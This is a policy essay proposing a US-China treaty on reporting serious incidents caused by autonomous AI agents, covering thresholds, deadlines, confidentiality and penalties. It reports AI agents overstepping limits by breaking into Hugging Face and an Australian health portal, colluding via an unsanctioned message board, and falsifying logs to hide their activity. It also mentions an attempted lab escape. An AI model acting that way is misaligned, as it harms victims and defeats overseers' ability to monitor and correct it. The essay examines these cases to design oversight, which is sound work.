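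Supporters of a universal agreement say that rules for a technology affecting everyone need everyone's consent. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, the two leading powers had agreed to talk and to warn each other. Negotiating a universal agreement would give any determined objector many chances to weaken it.

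The Trump administration's public position is close to a fourth option, accepting no binding limits. It argues that American companies would obey limits while Chinese ones caught up or cheated. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. That makes each side suspicious of a freeze. But the administration's argument is much weaker against measures that don't slow anyone down. Bessent himself said that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

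Chinese proposals for the dialogue are more specific about reporting than about limits. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, calls for shared definitions of major risk and serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents the two countries must report, how quickly, what information they share, and what happens if one fails to report. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A California state senator told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation while Washington moved more slowly.

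### A worked agreement on incidents

If the two governments want to turn their channel into a written agreement on serious incidents caused by autonomous agents (AI programs that act on computers with little supervision), they have a precedent in the response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet authorities announced the accident two days later, after Sweden had detected radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Agreement was easier because the convention did not require any state to close a reactor.

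The United States and China should be the first parties, because they host most of the leading developers. Other countries could join by accepting the same text. Members would also have to warn any country affected by an incident, even if that country had not joined.

The threshold for a report is harder to settle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

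Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how much the wording matters. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to VOA, citing Reuters, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

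| Threshold | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in the US or China | Met | Not met |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not met | Depends on what the agent did with the data |
| Threat to national security | Each government could argue either way | Washington or Beijing might count only threats to itself |

A better rule would require a report when an agent enters or changes a computer system that nobody had authorised it to attack, and at least one of these is also true:

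- The system belongs to a government or an essential service, such as a hospital.
- The agent hid its actions or continued after someone tried to stop it.
- More than 100 agents took part (an invented number).

The Hugging Face attack meets the second and third conditions, and the Australian breach meets the first. The phrase "authorised to attack" matters because OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking. If the rule covered only agents that attacked without instructions, OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack was part of an exercise.

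Any threshold written after these two cases will fit them, so negotiators should test it on others. It would cover Chan's hospital but not a model that tried to escape from a laboratory and failed, although that might be the most useful warning. Governments could invite voluntary reports of such near misses.

The threshold also leaves out deliberate attacks, because neither government will report its own hacking. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes these attacks from research accidents, but a victim may not be able to tell which it has suffered. The agreement should therefore let either government ask whether an incident was an accident and require the other to answer within a day.

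### From a company to the other government

A government can't report incidents that its companies conceal. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report certain safety incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but mainly cover attacks on the operator's own network. Both countries would need a rule requiring developers to report attacks by their AI agents on others.

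Suppose a developer must tell its government within 24 hours of suspecting its agents of an attack, and the government must tell its counterpart within another 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Under these deadlines, China would have received notice by 22 July, eleven days after the attack began.

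A preliminary notice would be faster. If governments had been required to notify each other of any serious attack that appeared to come from AI agents, whoever owned them, Washington could have warned Beijing by 17 July. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so they would have had reason to check whether anyone had tampered with those models. Developers would also have to store their logs where agents could not alter them.

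The notices should go to technical staff on duty around the clock. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The United States and the Soviet Union opened similar offices in 1988 to exchange notices about missile launches and other military activities. Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both countries' leaders should be told quickly.

A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The agreement should therefore count a notice as delivered once the sender transmits it, and bar either side from suspending the channel during a trade dispute.

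### Secrets and missed reports

A notice has to help the other country defend itself without giving it a working attack or a company's technology. It could state when the incident happened, what kind of system the agents entered, whether they were still active and how to recognise them. It would leave out model weights, training methods and the names of private victims. The sender could withhold the details of a software flaw until engineers had fixed it, for up to 30 days. If the flaw was already putting hospitals at risk in the other country, waiting could do more harm than disclosure, so the sender would have to explain how to block the attack.

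Confidentiality also affects whether companies report incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident publicly would cost a company $200 million in business, and that a hidden incident has a 40 percent chance of coming out. If the company would also be fined when a hidden incident came out, its expected loss from hiding is 40 percent of the sum of $200 million and the fine, so the fine must exceed $300 million to make reporting cheaper. If confidentiality cuts the loss from reporting to $50 million, the company has reason to report even without a fine, because hiding would cost it $80 million on average. A company that thinks it will never be found out will still hide the incident.

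If one government suspects that the other has missed a report, it could demand a written answer within 48 hours and then a meeting of technical staff within two weeks. If it still wasn't satisfied, it could withhold detailed reports for six months, but not urgent warnings. This penalty is mild, and Yuyuan Tantian's call for real constraints suggests that some in China would want a harsher one. But a tariff would draw the channel into the trade dispute and give a government more reason to deny that anything had happened.

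The agreement would catch failures to report mainly when victims noticed the attack. Hugging Face and Australia both learned of the attacks on them. An accident confined to a company's own network could stay hidden for years unless an employee spoke up.

### If one of the two refuses

If China refuses to join, the United States could sign the same text with its allies, and they would still benefit from one another's warnings. They would know less about accidents in China and might mistake one for a deliberate attack. To reduce that danger, they could answer Chinese questions and warn China when an incident affected it. They could reserve detailed technical reports for members, which would give China some reason to join later.

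An American refusal would be worse for the agreement, because an American company's agents caused both test cases. Other countries could still require reports from any developer that did business with them. European Union law already makes developers of the most advanced general-purpose models report serious incidents to EU authorities. But a company might withhold some products to avoid the rule, and other countries would have trouble checking what happened at its American sites.

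The remaining members could keep the agreement even if one state stayed out. Sending a warning is a small burden and doesn't stop their companies from developing AI, so they need not fear falling behind that state.

### When the aim is a limit on training

If members of an agreement that limits AI training stopped enlarging their models for a year while another leading AI state continued, that state would gain a year of progress on them. The United States and China would therefore both have to accept the limit before it took effect. Smaller countries could join later, as long as they couldn't yet carry out a prohibited training run.

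The timetable would also need to change. A break-in has victims who may report it, but inspectors have to find a forbidden training run before it ends. The 2015 Iran deal allowed up to 24 days between a written request and access to a suspicious site. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If inspectors asked for access on the first day and waited the full 24 days, they would arrive with five days left. If they asked a week later and waited as long, the run would be over. The agreement would therefore need permanent monitoring of large data centres, which would expose far more company secrets than an occasional notice would.

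Withholding technical reports for six months would be too weak a penalty for a secret training run. Letting the other side resume its own training would at least keep it from falling further behind, but if the accusation was wrong, this would restart the race needlessly.

A conditional treaty that used incident reports to decide when to pause development would also discourage companies from reporting. In the earlier illustration, confidentiality cut the loss from reporting to $50 million. If a report could trigger a pause costing the company $1 billion, the company would have reason to report only if the fine for not reporting exceeded $1.425 billion, assuming the same 40 percent chance of discovery and the same pause if the incident came out. Its government might also prefer not to know about incidents. The reporting agreement should therefore guarantee that no single report can trigger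 a pause, and a treaty limiting training should rely mainly on its own audits.
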